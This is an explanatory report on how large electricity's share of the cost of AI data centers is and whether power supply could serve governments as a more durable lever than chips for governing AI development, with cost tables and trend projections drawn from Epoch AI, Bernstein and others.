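# Electricity as a cost of AI computing and as a means of controlling it

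## What is the argument, and what does a reader need to know to judge it?

Companies train and run large AI models in data centers, which are warehouses full of specialized chips. A single data center can draw as much electricity as a small city. At the end of 2025, the world's AI data centers had a combined power capacity of about 30 gigawatts (GW), roughly the peak demand of New York State, according to *AI energy use* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that the power needed to train a leading model doubles every year.

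Some people expect electricity to replace chips as the main cost of AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the cost of intelligence would end up close to the cost of electricity once data center production is automated. Governments that want to influence AI have so far done so largely through chips, for instance by restricting exports to rival countries. Researchers call this compute governance, which means steering AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting the computation it needs. The argument is that if electricity becomes the main cost, governments could get longer-lasting control over AI through substations and power lines than through chips.

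### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has five steps, each with one or more questions that test it:

1. Chips get cheaper per operation. (*Would cheaper chips make electricity the larger cost?*)
2. Electricity does not. (*Would cheaper chips make electricity the larger cost?*)
3. So power becomes the main cost of large-scale AI. (*How large a share of the cost is electricity today?*)
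4. Power infrastructure is large, fixed in place and slow to build. (*How does a data center get its power, and how long does it take?* and *Is it power or chips that limits AI computing now?*)
5. So electricity is the better long-run point of control. (*How have governments already used electricity supply to control computing?*, *What AI rules could be attached to electricity supply?*, *What can outsiders learn from a site's size and power use?* and *Which control would last longer, electricity or chips?*)

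Both claims about price trends have decent support. The computation that a dollar of hardware delivers, its price-performance, doubles roughly every two to two and a half years, according to earlier chip studies cited in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Electricity has no similar trend. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) shows that the average US price, after inflation, has moved between about 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour since 2000.

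Newer chips also need less electricity for each operation, so these trends do not by themselves make power the main cost. Epoch AI estimates that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40 percent a year. A doubling of price-performance every two to two and a half years is a gain of 32 to 41 percent a year, which is nearly the same. If a $30,000 chip draws one kilowatt, and its successor has the same price and power draw but does twice the work, each operation costs half as much and electricity's share of the total cost is unchanged. That share rises only if the hardware price per watt falls, for example if the successor draws one kilowatt but costs $15,000.

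Slow construction also gives regulators only limited control. When a project needs a substation that takes years to build, a regulator has time to notice the project and can withhold the substation. Both advantages shrink if the developer can bring in its own gas turbines. Ostrovsky recounts that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used turbines to get a 140-megawatt data center running in 122 days. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that even the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years.

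### From the chip to the substation

A recent training run is a single calculation of around 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. To finish in a reasonable time, developers split the work across many AI accelerators, chips designed for this kind of arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that xAI trained its Grok 4 model on hardware equal to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Analysts often use such "H100-equivalents" because chips differ in speed.

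The chips have to exchange results constantly, so engineers pack them close together. Nvidia's NVL72, a common design, is a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 GPUs and their supporting processors. It uses over 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes, while a cabinet in an ordinary data center uses about 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water. Large chillers outside the building then get rid of the heat, either by evaporating some of the water in a cooling tower or by blowing air over refrigerated coils.

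Rows of these racks fill a hall, and several halls make a site. Electricity arrives from the grid at high voltage, and transformers in a substation lower the voltage. Some operators also generate power on site, usually from natural gas, and nearly all keep diesel generators for emergencies. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, covers 875 acres, involves $32 billion of construction and equipment, and requires as much electricity as the city of Seattle.

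Much of a site's power never reaches a GPU. Epoch AI used Nvidia's specifications to estimate where the power goes at peak operation. Of every 1,000 megawatts entering the site, about 714 reach the computing equipment, and the rest goes mostly to cooling and electrical losses. Switches and management machines use some of that 714, leaving about 627 for the servers, of which the GPUs use about 410. When outsiders use a site's power supply to estimate how many chips it holds, their estimate depends on all of these ratios.

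By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026, doubling every seven months. The record for power capacity has doubled more slowly, every ten months. The difference again comes from energy efficiency. Computing capacity grew by a factor of 3.3 a year and power capacity by a factor of 2.3, so computation per watt rose by about 40 percent a year.

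### Units and kinds of cost

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy, measured in watt-hours, is the total amount it has used. A machine that draws one megawatt (MW) for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). Seattle uses 9 million MWh a year, which over 8,760 hours is an average draw of about 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW. Ostrovsky estimates that a typical reply from a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a 10-watt bulb uses in five minutes. Both units matter here because a grid connection has a limit in megawatts, while most of an electricity bill depends on megawatt-hours.

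Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total power a data center draws divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. A site with 100 MW of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.4 draws 140 MW. A site's PUE varies over time. Epoch AI uses 1.4 for a site at full load and, in a separate model of yearly costs, an average of 1.14. The peak figure affects how large a power connection the site needs, while the average affects what its owner pays for electricity, so confusing the two can make an estimate wrong by about a fifth.

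Capital cost is money the owner spends once, such as the price of the servers, the building or the substation. Running cost recurs: electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour (the price in Epoch AI's model), repairs, wages. To add the two together, analysts turn capital cost into a yearly charge, the annualized cost. They multiply the purchase price by a capital recovery factor,

r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

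where n is the number of years the equipment lasts and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that the owner's money could have earned elsewhere. A $1,000 server that lasts five years, at a discount rate of 10 percent, costs $264 a year. Plain division would give $200, and the other $64 is the price of having the money tied up.

Epoch AI's model covers a typical American site with 1 GW of computing equipment. It uses factors of 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer, so a billion dollars of servers costs $240 million a year and a billion dollars of buildings costs $130 million. The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year on the model's standard assumptions, $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The electricity bill is the same in every case, so its share of the total is almost twice as large with seven-year equipment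 as with three-year equipment. Any estimate of electricity's share of AI costs therefore depends on an assumption about how long the equipment lasts.

### Why compute governance settled on chips

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, began with the usual list of what goes into an AI system: data, algorithms, computing power ("compute") and the skilled people who combine them. They argued that compute is unusually important to the result and unusually easy to govern, and they gave four properties that make it so.

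Large amounts of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 MW even before cooling, and it needs a large building with complicated permits. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. It also concedes that an owner could put a site underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal which model is running there.

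Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it. Published ideas are harder to restrict, as the US government found when it tried and failed to limit access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory, whereas there is no good unit for talent. Its supply chain is concentrated, since TSMC makes most of the advanced chips on machines that only ASML builds. The authors rated compute "high" on all four properties and rated no other input "high" on any of them.

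Electricity is secondary in this scheme. The authors propose to register, allocate or restrict chips. They discuss electricity under detectability because a heavy power draw is one sign that could help an outsider find a cluster of chips.

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the same authors, including Heim and Anderljung, acknowledges that this approach could weaken. As hardware and algorithms improve, any given capability takes less computing power and less money, so it becomes harder to detect and to withhold. The summary answers that the most capable models will still take the most compute, which keeps the number of developers small. This weakness is a reason to consider electricity as an alternative, but it affects electricity too, because a capability that takes fewer operations, on chips that use less energy for each one, also takes fewer megawatts.

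In *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model*, Gao, Mittal and colleagues (2025) made an early explicit case for energy as a means of controlling AI. They added energy, and human beings with their organizations, to the list of data, algorithms and compute. They argued that energy supply is "a key lever for policymakers" because governments already approve, restrict and modify energy projects. They also wrote that energy use is easy to measure and can stand in for the amount of computation. They surveyed AI rules as of June 2024 and found none on AI's energy use in the European Union or China.

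Gao and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their claim. It consists largely of a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centers' energy demand would rise 160 percent by 2030, investments by technology companies, and remarks by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Altman about power shortages. This evidence suggests that electricity is, or soon will be, hard to get, but it doesn't show that a regulator could use electricity to steer AI. Gao and colleagues also compared energy with chips on only one of the properties that made chips attractive for this purpose, measurability.

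### Three claims that people run together

"Electricity is scarce", "electricity is expensive" and "electricity is how to control AI" are different claims that are easy to confuse. Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2025 that the cost of AI "will converge to the cost of energy" and that the abundance of energy would limit the abundance of AI, in a passage quoted by City Journal, a policy magazine. The first statement is about price and the second is about quantity, so someone could accept either and reject the other.

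The cost claim is that electricity is the largest expense in AI computing. The constraint claim is that electricity is the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits output at a given moment, whatever its price. A data center full of chips that have already been bought can't compute anything until its substation supplies power, even if that power would cost very little compared with the chips. Ostrovsky gives a similar account of the industry, in which energy is cheap relative to hardware but companies have been held up waiting for grid connections. Conversely, an aluminum smelter spends a large part of its budget on electricity, but on a well-supplied grid it can buy as much as it is willing to pay for.

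Electricity's small share of cost makes some shortages easier to escape. On Epoch AI's inputs, electricity is well under a tenth of a site's yearly cost, so a developer could pay double for power from its own turbines and add well under a tenth to the total. A shortage that money can fix will therefore not hold such a developer back for long, but a lack of turbines and transformers, or a refused permit, could.

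*Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI, gives reasons to doubt both claims, at least for the recent past. It projects an American AI electricity bill of about $23 billion in 2028, a small fraction of the revenue it expects. It also compares the 125 tokens (fragments of text) that AI systems produced per person per day in 2024 with the 44,500 that the available energy could have supported, and infers that hardware deployment was the limit. The comparison is good evidence that the country was not running out of energy for AI, but weaker evidence that hardware was the limit. People may not have wanted more text, and a national total does not show whether a particular site could get a grid connection.

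The control claim, that electricity is the best place for a government to intervene, depends on a different set of facts. An authority needs to be able to refuse supply, to tell an AI site from other large users, and to know that the developer can't get power elsewhere. If developers can generate their own electricity behind the meter (on the site, without using the public grid) or build in another country, electricity could be a poor means of control even if it is the largest cost and the binding constraint. Control could work rather well even where electricity is cheap and plentiful, if every large data center needed a permit to switch on and the permit came with conditions about AI.

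## How large a share of the cost is electricity today?

Electricity is about 7 percent of the yearly cost of a typical large AI data center in the United States. If the cost of power also includes transformers, generators and cooling equipment, the share rises to between a quarter and a third. Power isn't the main cost on either definition, though both figures depend heavily on some of their assumptions.

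### The electricity bill

The 7 percent comes from Epoch AI's model of a site with 1 GW of computing equipment, which costs about $8.5 billion a year. The imagined owner is a large American cloud company that fills the site with Nvidia's NVL72 racks and buys all its power from the grid. Its yearly electricity bill is

1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × 8.34 cents per kWh ≈ $0.59 billion

The 1 GW is what the computing equipment would draw if every machine ran at its rated maximum. The 1.14 is the average PUE, and the 0.71 is the utilization rate, which is below 1 because machines spend part of the year idle or working below full power. Multiplying the three gives an average draw of 0.81 GW, or 7.1 million MWh over a year, about four-fifths of what Seattle uses.

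The price is an average of what industrial customers paid in each state in 2024, weighted toward states with more data center projects. It is roughly half the 15 to 20 cents that Ostrovsky gives as the national average. Dividing $0.59 billion by $8.5 billion gives 7 percent.

### The other 93 percent

Servers take most of the rest. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts them at 60 percent of the yearly total, and gives the site's up-front cost as $38 billion and its running costs as $0.9 billion a year. The remaining shares follow from these figures and the two capital recovery factors. Subtracting running costs from the total leaves $7.6 billion a year in capital charges. If C is the up-front cost of computing equipment and B is the up-front cost of the building and its connections, both in billions of dollars, then

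C + B = 38

0.24 C + 0.13 B = 7.6

which gives about 24 for C and 14 for B. Taking the servers out of C leaves the networking.

| Item | Up-front cost | Cost per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $21 billion | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Building, substation and external cabling | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | 21% |
| Networking | $3 billion | $0.7 billion | 8% |
| Electricity | none | $0.6 billion | 7% |
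| Maintenance, wages, land, tax and water | none | $0.3 billion | 4% |

Rounding in the inputs could move the building and networking shares by two or three percentage points. The order, with electricity fourth, is probably right, since Epoch AI also names servers, the facility and networking as the three biggest components.

The substation is a small part of the second row. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) priced a 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion was for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the data center itself and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. An earlier draft describes the power infrastructure as substations, transmission upgrades and grid interconnection. Scaled up to Epoch AI's site and converted to a yearly charge, this infrastructure comes to about $300 million, or 3 to 4 percent of the total.

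Electricity's share of yearly cost can understate how much it matters to a particular decision. Once the owner has paid for the chips and the building, shutting the site down avoids only the $0.9 billion of running costs, and electricity is about two-thirds of that. The price of power would therefore matter much more to an owner deciding whether to keep five-year-old chips switched on than to someone deciding whether to build a new site. Capital costs are so much larger than running costs that a month without power at a finished site wastes about $630 million in capital charges, more than a year's electricity bill.

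### What happens when the assumptions change

Electricity's share depends on how long the equipment lasts, how hard it runs and what power costs. The table below varies these one at a time, then all together in the direction that raises electricity's share. The totals for three-year and seven-year equipment are from Epoch AI, and the other figures are calculated from the formula above.

| Assumption | Electricity per year | Total per year | Electricity's share |
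|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | 7% |
| Computing equipment lasts three years | $0.59 billion | $13 billion | 5% |
| Computing equipment lasts seven years | $0.59 billion | $7 billion | 8% |
| Every machine at full power all year | $0.83 billion | $8.7 billion | 10% |
| Electricity price triples, to 25 cents | $1.77 billion | $9.7 billion | 18% |
| Seven-year life, full power and tripled price | $2.5 billion | $8.9 billion | 28% |

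Price has the biggest effect on electricity's share of the cost, and tripling it is a severe test. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If a site's whole electricity bill rose by that much, electricity's share would go from 7 to 12 percent. The real increase would be smaller, because the bill also covers delivery through the grid. The electricity bill would equal the cost of the servers only if the price reached about 72 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than eight times the price Epoch AI uses.

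GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* estimates that the total cost of building and running a 100-megawatt site is similar in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Energy is cheaper in the United States, but higher construction costs offset the savings. GovAI calls these estimates provisional, partly because nobody had yet built a site of that size in the Emirates. Epoch AI built its own model on the one in this report.

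The $8.5 billion total is less certain than it looks. The earlier model gave $10.8 million a year per megawatt, and the update, which uses different servers and some newer prices, gives $8.5 million. That revision of a fifth is large, but on its own it would change electricity's share of the cost by only a percentage point or two.

### Adding the equipment that delivers power and removes heat

The electricity bill doesn't include the cost of transformers, chillers, diesel generators, or the batteries that carry the load through a brief interruption. A site needs this equipment only because its chips use power. Someone who says that power is a major cost of AI may well be including the equipment, which is reasonable.

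The broker Bernstein published a breakdown of these costs, which *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, summarizes. Bernstein put the cost of building 1 GW of AI data center capacity at about $35 billion. GPUs take 39 percent of that and networking 13 percent. Mechanical and electrical systems take close to a third:

- generators and turbines, about 6 percent
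- transformers, about 5 percent
- uninterruptible power supplies (the batteries), about 4 percent
- cooling, about 4 percent
- other mechanical and electrical items, about 14 percent

The one-third share of up-front cost and the 7 percent figure measure different things. The up-front total excludes electricity. It also counts a dollar spent on transformers the same as a dollar spent on servers, although servers wear out or become obsolete much sooner.

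In Bernstein's figures, mechanical and electrical systems cost about $11.6 billion, a third of the site's up-front cost. Epoch AI's recovery factors convert that to $1.5 billion a year, or 22 percent of the site's annual capital charges of about $6.8 billion. Bernstein's analyst, Stacy Rasgon, also said that the true costs are weighted even more heavily toward servers and networking because they depreciate faster.

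Bernstein estimated an electricity bill of $1.3 billion a year, which is what a 1 GW site would pay at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour if it drew full power all year. Including this bill, power and cooling together make up about 35 percent of the cost of equipment and electricity. With Epoch AI's lower electricity price and utilization rate, the share falls to 28 percent.

The same calculation can be done with Epoch AI's model. In Bernstein's breakdown, mechanical and electrical systems make up nearly four-fifths of the cost of everything other than computing hardware. If that holds for Epoch AI's site, the power and cooling equipment costs about $1.4 billion a year. Adding the $0.59 billion electricity bill brings the total to about $2 billion, or about 24 percent of the site's $8.5 billion annual cost. The share couldn't be much higher, because everything in the model except servers and networking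 adds up to only 32 percent, including the walls, land and taxes.

Some power equipment sits inside the racks and is counted in the price of the computers. Bernstein expects spending on these components to rise to as much as seven or eight times its current level with the move to 800-volt designs by 2027. As that spending grows, power costs will get harder to separate from computing costs.

### Why estimates disagree

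Published costs per gigawatt range from about $30 billion to $60 billion, partly because they count the power of different equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, for the same sites. The facility figure is lower because that gigawatt also has to run the cooling and network switches, so it supports fewer servers. Epoch AI's 2026 figure is $38 billion per gigawatt of power for all computing equipment, which is about 1.14 times server power. Converted to that basis, the 2025 figure of $44 billion becomes $38.6 billion, close to the 2026 figure.

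The split of up-front cost between computing equipment and everything else varies less across estimates than the total does. Everything else accounts for 32 percent in both Epoch AI's 2025 estimate and Van Nieuwerburgh's, about 36 percent in the 2026 model, and 42 percent in Bernstein's estimate. Nvidia's figure of $50 to $60 billion per gigawatt is the outlier on total cost, which Bernstein attributes to Nvidia looking ahead to more expensive generations of chips.

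The highest estimate for power comes from a forum post, *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), which estimates that 1 GW of computing costs $9 to $11 billion a year: $1 to $2 billion for infrastructure, $6 to $7 billion for hardware, and $2 to $2.5 billion for electricity, maintenance and other operating expenses. Infrastructure and operating expenses together would then be a third to two-fifths of the total.

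That share is probably too high. The operating figure is more than twice Epoch AI's. Electricity alone would cost $2 billion at Epoch AI's site only if the machines ran at full power all year and electricity cost 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The hardware figure is also low, because it spreads $30 to $35 billion evenly over five years and leaves out the cost of capital. Epoch AI's factor for annualizing hardware costs would give $7.2 to $8.4 billion a year.

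Electricity's share also depends on whose costs are counted. In a colocation data center, a landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenants bring their own servers. Electricity can therefore be one of the landlord's largest costs but only a small part of the costs of a tenant who bought the chips. The consultancy McKinsey finds that energy explains much of the difference in the cost of AI colocation sites between countries. Removing the servers and networking from Epoch AI's model leaves $2.7 billion a year, and electricity is 22 percent of that.

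### The older estimate for training runs

Before anyone published detailed models of gigawatt sites, the usual source on this question was *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which estimated the cost of training 41 leading models released up to the end of 2023. The paper calculated each run's electricity cost much as Epoch AI does for a whole site, by multiplying the hours the chips ran by their rated power, the average fraction of that power they drew, the data center's PUE and the price of electricity.

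Cottier and colleagues estimated that energy made up 2 to 6 percent of the full cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, including failed experiments and research staff's pay. Staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent, including equity. For the final training runs alone, without staff costs, the chips averaged 44 percent, the rest of the servers 29 percent and the connections between servers 17 percent, which leaves about a tenth for energy.

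The second answer is a better comparison for a data center, although Cottier and colleagues did not count the cost of the building. Epoch AI's 2026 model gives 9 percent when it is also limited to servers, networking and electricity. Electricity's share has therefore hardly changed between the hardware of 2016 to 2023 and Nvidia's current racks, though the match is partly luck because the two methods calculate hardware costs differently. Cottier and colleagues counted the value that chips lose as better ones appear, about 28 percent in the first year.

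The 2 to 6 percent figure is less likely to be accurate today. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, on hardware that cost $800 million to buy. Spending on computing has grown since then. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its payroll is very unlikely to have grown as quickly. If staff are now a smaller part of the cost of developing a model, hardware and electricity are both a larger part, and energy's share should be closer to the tenth that Cottier and colleagues found when they excluded staff.

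Experiments have a similar effect. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times as much computation as its final training run. Ostrovsky presents more recent estimates that the final run accounts for less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which makes the multiple more than 4. Experiments use chips and electricity in roughly the same proportion as the final run, but they increase the cost of both relative to salaries.

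### What the model leaves out

Epoch AI describes a typical site, but electricity prices, land costs, wages and tax treatment vary by state. It sets sales tax at zero because most states exempt data center equipment, and it estimates property tax discounts from public records that are often incomplete. A developer without such discounts would pay more in total, so electricity's share would be slightly smaller.

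Epoch AI's most important omission is on-site generation. It assumes the site gets all its power from the grid, but many new projects won't. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity that would serve data centers directly. Epoch AI acknowledges that a private power plant would probably raise the cost of the facility and could change the cost of energy.

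If a power plant lasts as long as the building, the recovery factor for buildings applies to it too, and each billion dollars spent on the plant adds roughly $130 million a year, or 1.5 percent of the site's total annual cost, before fuel. The plant also has to cover peak demand, which is well above the average draw of 0.81 GW. At Epoch AI's peak PUE of 1.4, a site with no grid connection needs at least 1.4 GW of generating capacity, plus some spare for breakdowns.

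A private plant would also move costs from one category to another. The price of grid electricity includes the cost of power stations and lines, whereas a developer with its own turbines pays for the plant up front and then buys mainly gas and maintenance. Its energy bill could therefore fall below 7 percent of the total even if it spends more on power overall. Only the broader definition would show that increase.

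## Would cheaper chips make electricity the larger cost?

On current trends, electricity probably won't become the larger cost for decades. At Epoch AI's model site, it costs about a tenth as much as the computing hardware. The two would cost the same if hardware sold for about $2.50 per watt of power it draws, but it sells for about $24. A lower price per operation doesn't close that gap by itself, because newer chips also use less electricity for each operation.

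### The ratio of energy cost to hardware cost

Koomey, Belady and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Trends over Time in Performance, Costs, and Energy Use for Servers*, a report for Microsoft and Intel, gave a formula for the power that a dollar of ordinary servers draws:

watts per dollar of hardware = performance per dollar ÷ performance per watt

Whenever performance per dollar grows faster than performance per watt, each dollar spent on servers brings a bigger electricity bill with it. Turning the formula upside down gives the hardware price per watt. The ratio of yearly costs is then

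energy cost ÷ hardware cost = e ÷ (k × h)

where e is the yearly cost of electricity for one watt of computing equipment, h is the hardware price per watt, and k is the capital recovery factor. If k and the way the machines run stay the same, each year multiplies the ratio by

(1 + a) × (1 + p) ÷ (1 + b)

where a is the yearly gain in price-performance, b is the yearly gain in energy efficiency, and p is the yearly rise in the price of electricity after inflation. With a flat electricity price, the ratio grows only if a is larger than b.

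Koomey and colleagues considered a case where performance per dollar doubles over two years. If performance per watt also doubles, the total cost of a computation halves. If performance per watt stays the same, each dollar of servers draws twice as much power and needs twice as much cooling, so the cost of a computation falls by only 32 percent. They based these numbers on a data center for financial firms, where power and cooling made up a larger share of the cost than they do at an AI site. With Epoch AI's costs and a similar method, the cost of a computation would fall by about 38 percent if performance per watt stayed the same.

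### The crossover price

The electricity bill at Epoch AI's site comes to about $0.59 a year for each watt of computing equipment.

The yearly charge for the hardware is 0.24 times its price, so the two costs are equal when

h = 0.59 ÷ 0.24 ≈ $2.50 per watt

The servers and networking at the same site cost about $24 billion per gigawatt, or $24 per watt. Other estimates are higher. *GPU Cost per kW_IT*, an anonymous cost sheet, gives about $26 per watt for a 120-kilowatt NVL72 rack, and $32.50 with networking and storage. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites a Bernstein breakdown in which the computing hardware in a rack costs $3.4 million, or $28 per watt at 120 kilowatts.

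At the crossover price, that rack would cost about $300,000. Computing hardware can be that cheap relative to its power draw, as in cryptocurrency mining, where electricity is the main cost. AI hardware would have to get about ten times cheaper per watt to reach that price.

### How fast is the ratio changing?

Epoch AI finds that the price-performance of AI chips has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023, faster than the 32 to 41 percent in earlier studies. It divided the total performance of the AI chips that companies bought each quarter, covering 24 kinds of chip, by what they paid in constant 2025 dollars. It also adjusted for numerical precision, so a chip is not rated twice as good because it calculates with numbers half as long.

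The best evidence on energy efficiency is Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and Google's TPUs had doubled about every two years. In 2026, Epoch AI still puts the improvement at roughly 40 percent a year.

Together, gains of 49 and 40 percent raise the ratio of energy cost to hardware cost by about 6 percent a year. Starting from one to ten, electricity would catch up with hardware in about 37 years. The answer is very sensitive to the rates:

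| Yearly gain in price-performance | Yearly gain in energy efficiency | Years until electricity equals hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 20 |
| 40% | 40% | Never |
| 49% | 40% | 37 |
| 66% | 40% | 14 |
| 36% | 40% | Never |
| 49% | None | 6 |

The 36 and 66 percent rows use the ends of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for price-performance. Even the direction of the trend is therefore uncertain, without counting any error in the efficiency figure.

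The 49 percent and 40 percent figures also measure different things. The price-performance figure covers what companies bought over three years, weighted by spending, while the efficiency figure covers leading chips over a longer period. An older Epoch AI analysis is a better match for the efficiency figure because it also covered leading chips, and it found that they became only 30 percent more cost-effective each year. With efficiency improving by 40 percent a year, the cost of powering chips would have fallen by about 7 percent a year relative to the cost of hardware.

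Three years is a short period for measuring this trend, because price-performance improves in jumps. In Epoch AI's data, it grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. But a longer comparison supports the 49 percent figure. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, which is also about 49 percent a year over nine years.

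### Recent prices per watt

The difference between two uncertain growth rates is an unreliable predictor of the future. The price of chips per watt is a more direct test, and it has recently been rising.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation follows Blackwell and again puts 72 GPUs in a rack. Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that a Vera Rubin rack costs large cloud companies about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. Part of that increase pays for extra power, so the price per rack alone does not show whether electricity would become the larger cost.

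Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles Nvidia's servers, says a 1 GW Rubin site holds up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The racks alone therefore cost $32 billion, or $32 per watt. If the gigawatt includes cooling and electrical losses, the price per watt of computing equipment is higher, perhaps $45.

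Foxconn also expects a power bill of $1.3 billion a year, the same as Bernstein's, and hardware depreciation six times as large. This ratio of one to six is closer to equality than one to ten, but it depends on a bill that implies full power all year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. With Epoch AI's electricity cost instead, the ratio is about one to thirteen.

Hardware tests show a smaller change in the same direction. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, measured early Rubin samples running the language model DeepSeek R1. The samples delivered 5.4 times the GB200's performance per megawatt and 5 times its performance per dollar. Dividing 5.4 by 5 shows that a megawatt of Rubin capacity costs about 8 percent more than a megawatt of GB200 capacity.

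NVIDIA cites data from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the Rubin tests, in which the GB300 delivers up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of the older Hopper generation, at a 35-fold lower cost per token. Energy efficiency again improved more than cost, though "up to" figures chosen by a seller are weak evidence.

It is less clear whether the price per watt rose or fell from Hopper to Blackwell. *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts a server with eight H100s at over $200,000 and up to 10.2 kilowatts, which is at least $20 per watt. That suggests a rise to Blackwell's $24. But Epoch AI's estimate of a site's total yearly cost per megawatt fell by a fifth when Epoch replaced H100 servers with GB200 racks in its model and updated some prices, so the price per watt may have fallen.

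Memory explains part of the recent increase. In the Morgan Stanley estimate, it makes up around a quarter of the Rubin rack's cost, or nearly $2 million. Without any memory, the rack would still cost almost 50% more than a complete GB300 rack. A later design could cost far more. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million* describes a rack with 144 GPUs and four times the GB300 rack's high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory mounted beside the processor). The high-bandwidth memory would cost about $1.5 million, up from $317,000, mostly because there is more of it. The price per gigabyte rises by only about a fifth.

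If memory prices fall back, hardware will get cheaper per watt and electricity's share will rise a little. A drop of a quarter would bring Foxconn's figure of $32 per watt down to $24, which is already the figure in Epoch AI's model.

### What could bring the crossover closer?

**Lower chip margins.** Nvidia keeps about 70 percent of its revenue after paying to make its products. Techflie (2025), a blog, reports Bernstein's calculation that Nvidia therefore receives nearly 30 percent of all spending on an AI data center as gross profit. Competition could reduce that share. If Nvidia sold its GPUs at cost, the price of computing hardware in Bernstein's breakdown would fall by 47 percent. The same reduction at Epoch AI's site would lower the price from $24 to about $13 per watt, still five times the crossover price.

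Google and Amazon already avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 about 1.9 times as much. Epoch AI warns that this comparison favors both chips because it uses what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners rather than what an outside customer would pay. Hardware cost per watt also can't be calculated from performance per dollar alone, because it depends on each chip's energy efficiency too.

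If the equipment lasted seven years, the yearly hardware charge at Epoch AI's site would fall from $5.8 billion to about $4.3 billion, and electricity would rise from 10 to 14 percent of that charge. Longer lifetimes can reduce the charge only so far, because money tied up in chips has a cost even if the chips never wear out. At a discount rate of 5 percent, $24 of hardware that lasted forever would still cost $1.20 a year, twice the electricity bill.

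A stall in efficiency gains would have the largest effect, if chips kept getting cheaper. If price-performance improved by 49 percent a year and efficiency did not improve at all, electricity would cost as much as the chips in about six years. Efficiency gains have slowed before. Koomey found in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that the peak efficiency of computers doubled every 1.6 years over the long run but only every 2.6 years after 2000. The slowdown came when shrinking a transistor stopped reducing its power use in proportion. Doubling every 2.6 years is a gain of about 31 percent a year, and at that rate electricity would catch up in about 17 to 18 years.

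Chip efficiency may also have a physical limit. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* gives a roughly 50 percent chance that standard silicon processors hit a ceiling at about 200 times the efficiency of the best chips at the time. If efficiency improved 40 percent a year, chips would reach that ceiling around 2039. If price-performance kept improving 49 percent a year, electricity would cost more than hardware about four years later. That is a big assumption, because chips would have to keep getting much cheaper to make without doing more work per watt.

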